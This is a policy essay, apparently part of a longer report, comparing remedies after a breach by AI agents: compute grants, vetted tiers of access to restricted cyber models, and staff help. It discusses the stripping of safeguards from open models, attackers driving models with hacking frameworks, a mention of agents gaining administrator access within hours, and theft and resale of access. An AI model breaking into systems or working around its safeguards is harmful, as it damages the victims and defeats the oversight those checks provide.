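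The best objection is that nobody can take back a published model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the publisher cannot see what they do with it or cut them off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that attackers already use cheap open models and resold access to hosted ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers direct these models with hacking frameworks originally designed for authorized testing. Open defensive tools can therefore help attackers too.

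The alliance admits that people can misuse open models but argues that closed models don't keep determined attackers out. The resale of hosted access supports this argument.

The objection is also weaker against a compute grant than against the release of a new model. Attackers can already download GLM 5.2, whether or not OpenAI pays for the chips Hugging Face runs it on. But if the community spent the $100 million on training an open model that was better at hacking than any public one, attackers would benefit too. An agreement could let recipients publish patches and detection tools freely but require outside review before they released a powerful model or an attack tool.

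### The case for vetting users

OpenAI and Anthropic prefer to keep their strongest models on their own or their partners' servers and relax the filters for people they have checked. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added stricter tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak, which removes many of the filters that block most security questions on OpenAI's ordinary models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026). Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to organizations it had selected. Since October, it has offered newer Mythos models through the three tiers set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

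| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Individuals and organizations | Individuals must verify their identity and use a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Organizations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | Identity check, with a decision in about two days |
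| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Proof of testing experience, with a decision in two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government and no set deadline |

Supporters of vetting can cite these programs as a good reply to Delangue. Hugging Face needed help with incident response and malware analysis, which the lowest tier at each company now covers. Anthropic already had a free program in July that could loosen the filters on Opus, though not on Fable. Hugging Face might have met fewer refusals if it had joined that program before the breach. Vetted access also gives defenders stronger models than the open ones available at the time, and developers can close misused accounts.

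But applying during an attack would be too late. The July agents gained administrator access within hours, while Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier in two days. Organizations therefore need approval before an attack, but many don't expect one.

Both companies acknowledge that approved users can still run into refusals. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue does not loosen the filters on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

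Those terms are reasonable for a service that could help criminals, but weak for a debt. A settlement that promised hosted access would need to name the tier and the models, and the recipients would need to be approved before the developer got credit toward the debt. The settlement could let the developer suspend an account immediately for suspected misuse, if an independent reviewer checked the decision within a few days. If a recipient lost access through no fault of its own, the developer should pay cash instead.

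Hosted access is also a poor way to reach a large community. OpenAI forbids approved users to share or resell Daybreak access, so Hugging Face could not pass its access on to the people Delangue wanted compute for, and each of them would have to apply. When Anthropic announced in April that it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, the software developer Willison called this bad news for people who were not trusted partners. Independent researchers can now apply to use the model's successors, so the exclusion is less severe.

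### Who profits from each answer

Like Hugging Face, Nvidia gains if customers decide that depending on a hosted model is dangerous, because it sells chips to people who run their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money each time someone uses their hosted models, and they would lose some of that business if open models were good enough. Their vetting programs can also bring in customers who stay after a grant ends, as Microsoft's free upgrades did.

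Amazon and Microsoft profit from both approaches. They belong to the alliance but also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The alliance says defenders need open and closed models, and Delangue wanted his community to use both. He and OpenAI disagree mostly about who should control access.

These interests don't make either argument wrong, but an AI developer that owes a remedy shouldn't be the one to decide that its own hosted product is the only safe way to provide it, and Hugging Face shouldn't decide alone that its community needs open models.

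### How donated access leaks

Free or discounted AI services attract resellers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a market that sells AI access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. Some sellers collect promotional credits through fake accounts, and others use accounts stolen from paying customers. Okta, the identity company where Kirk works, found one reseller that charged 5% to 15% of the official price and had nearly 900 active users. Another claimed to use credits meant for startups.

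At those prices, buyers would pay $5 million to $15 million for access with a list price of $100 million. A small nonprofit with $50,000 of credits it couldn't use might be able to sell them for a few thousand dollars, and criminals would have a reason to pose as small nonprofits.

Not every buyer plans an attack. Some want a lower price, and others live in countries where US developers don't offer their models. There seems to be no good estimate of how many buyers are attackers, but the NCSC's warning shows that resold access reaches some attackers.

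Choosing recipients carefully is less effective against theft, because the thief takes over a deserving recipient's account. Kirk analyzed data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that still worked. One organization's bill reached almost $1 million before it discovered the fraud. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also responded to a growing number of thefts of AI access keys.

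An administrator could reduce these losses in several ways:

- Identity checks make it expensive to create accounts in bulk. Okta recommends passkeys, which tie a login to a person's device, and has not yet seen them used in the sign-up fraud it tracks.
- Credentials that expire quickly are worth less to a thief, and limits on the networks from which a key works can make a stolen copy useless.
- Usage limits cap the loss when other checks fail.
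- Logs can reveal that an account belonging to a small utility has suddenly begun serving hundreds of people.

Okta sells several of these protections, but they are standard advice and cost little compared with a large grant.

Usage limits need some flexibility. Suppose a hospital normally uses $500 of credits a month and has a limit of $2,000. A thief could take at most $2,000 before the account stopped working. But if the hospital came under attack and needed $10,000 of analysis in two days, the limit would cut it off after the first $2,000. Someone at the fund would have to be available day and night to raise the limit.

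Logging conflicts with privacy in a similar way. Anthropic generally requires users in its program to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, and OpenAI's approval does not automatically exempt users from data storage. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store this data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce the problem if Anthropic could still monitor for misuse.

A recipient could also divert compute by renting its share to somebody else. Because nobody outside would see the prompts, an administrator might notice only that the chips were in use.

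### Help from the developer's own staff

OpenAI also provided staff time to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its employees worked on the forensic investigation, contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and helped Hugging Face's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their defenses. They knew things about the agents that an outside consultant could have learned only from the agent traces.

The drawback is that OpenAI's employees had a conflict of interest, because they were helping to establish facts that could later support a claim against OpenAI. They might also learn about weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems that were unrelated to the breach. Hugging Face could limit this by having them answer questions and explain traces without giving them accounts on its network. An independent company would still be better for red-team testing.

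Staff help is also scarce. Suppose OpenAI lent out 20 engineers for a year and each organization needed one engineer for two weeks. Allowing for some time off, they could help about 500 organizations, but OpenAI would have 20 fewer people to fix the problems that caused the breach. It could avoid this by paying outside engineers and keeping its own for questions only they can answer.

### Comparing the forms

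A recipient's independence depends on where the chips are. If OpenAI set aside $100 million of capacity in its own data centers, it might be able to cut recipients off or see some of their data. To get the independence that Hugging Face had in July, recipients would need their own machines or an account with an unrelated cloud company. The table assumes they have one or the other.

| | Compute the recipient controls | Hosted access to a restricted model | Help from the developer's staff |
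|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate if a model is already installed | Immediate with prior approval, otherwise days or weeks | Depends on who is free |
| Independence from the wrongdoer | High | Low, because the developer sets the rules and can end access | Low, because its employees take part in the work |
| Privacy | Data can stay in-house | The developer may keep records | Staff see whatever the recipient shows them |
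| Risk of misuse | Hard to detect, and users can remove a model's safeguards | Accounts can leak, but the developer can monitor and close them | Low |
| Usefulness to small organizations | Low without an engineer | Moderate, and higher if a partner runs it | High, but few can get it |

A company like Hugging Face should ask for compute it controls. It has engineers who can run an open model, data it shouldn't send elsewhere, and good reason not to depend on OpenAI in the next emergency. It should also ask OpenAI to have its staff explain the traces. Hosted access would also help the company search its own code, since that work can wait for approval and doesn't involve stolen credentials.

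Investigating breaches would use only a little of the money, though. If a victim needed an eight-chip server for two weeks, it would cost $13,440 at $5 per chip-hour, the rate that experts' estimates implied for newer Nvidia chips. At that price, $100 million could pay for more than 7,000 investigations. Most of Delangue's sum would have to go to larger projects, such as building defensive tools.

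The researchers who would build those tools also need compute they control, because they have to change models and run the same experiment many times. Some will want hosted access as well, to test their tools against the strongest models. Large software companies can already buy compute, so they gain most from access to a restricted model, and they can usually meet the vetting conditions.

Volunteers who maintain free software can use Anthropic's lowest tier or Daybreak Blue more easily than a server, if the access comes with paid help to handle the findings.

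Small hospitals and water utilities should not have to choose a model or run one. Anthropic allows approved security firms to use its models on behalf of customers, who receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A remedy could pay for such a service. The firm would hold the credentials, pass the identity checks and answer alerts at night. The hospital or utility would still have to trust the firm with its data, but it could choose one that had no stake in the incident.
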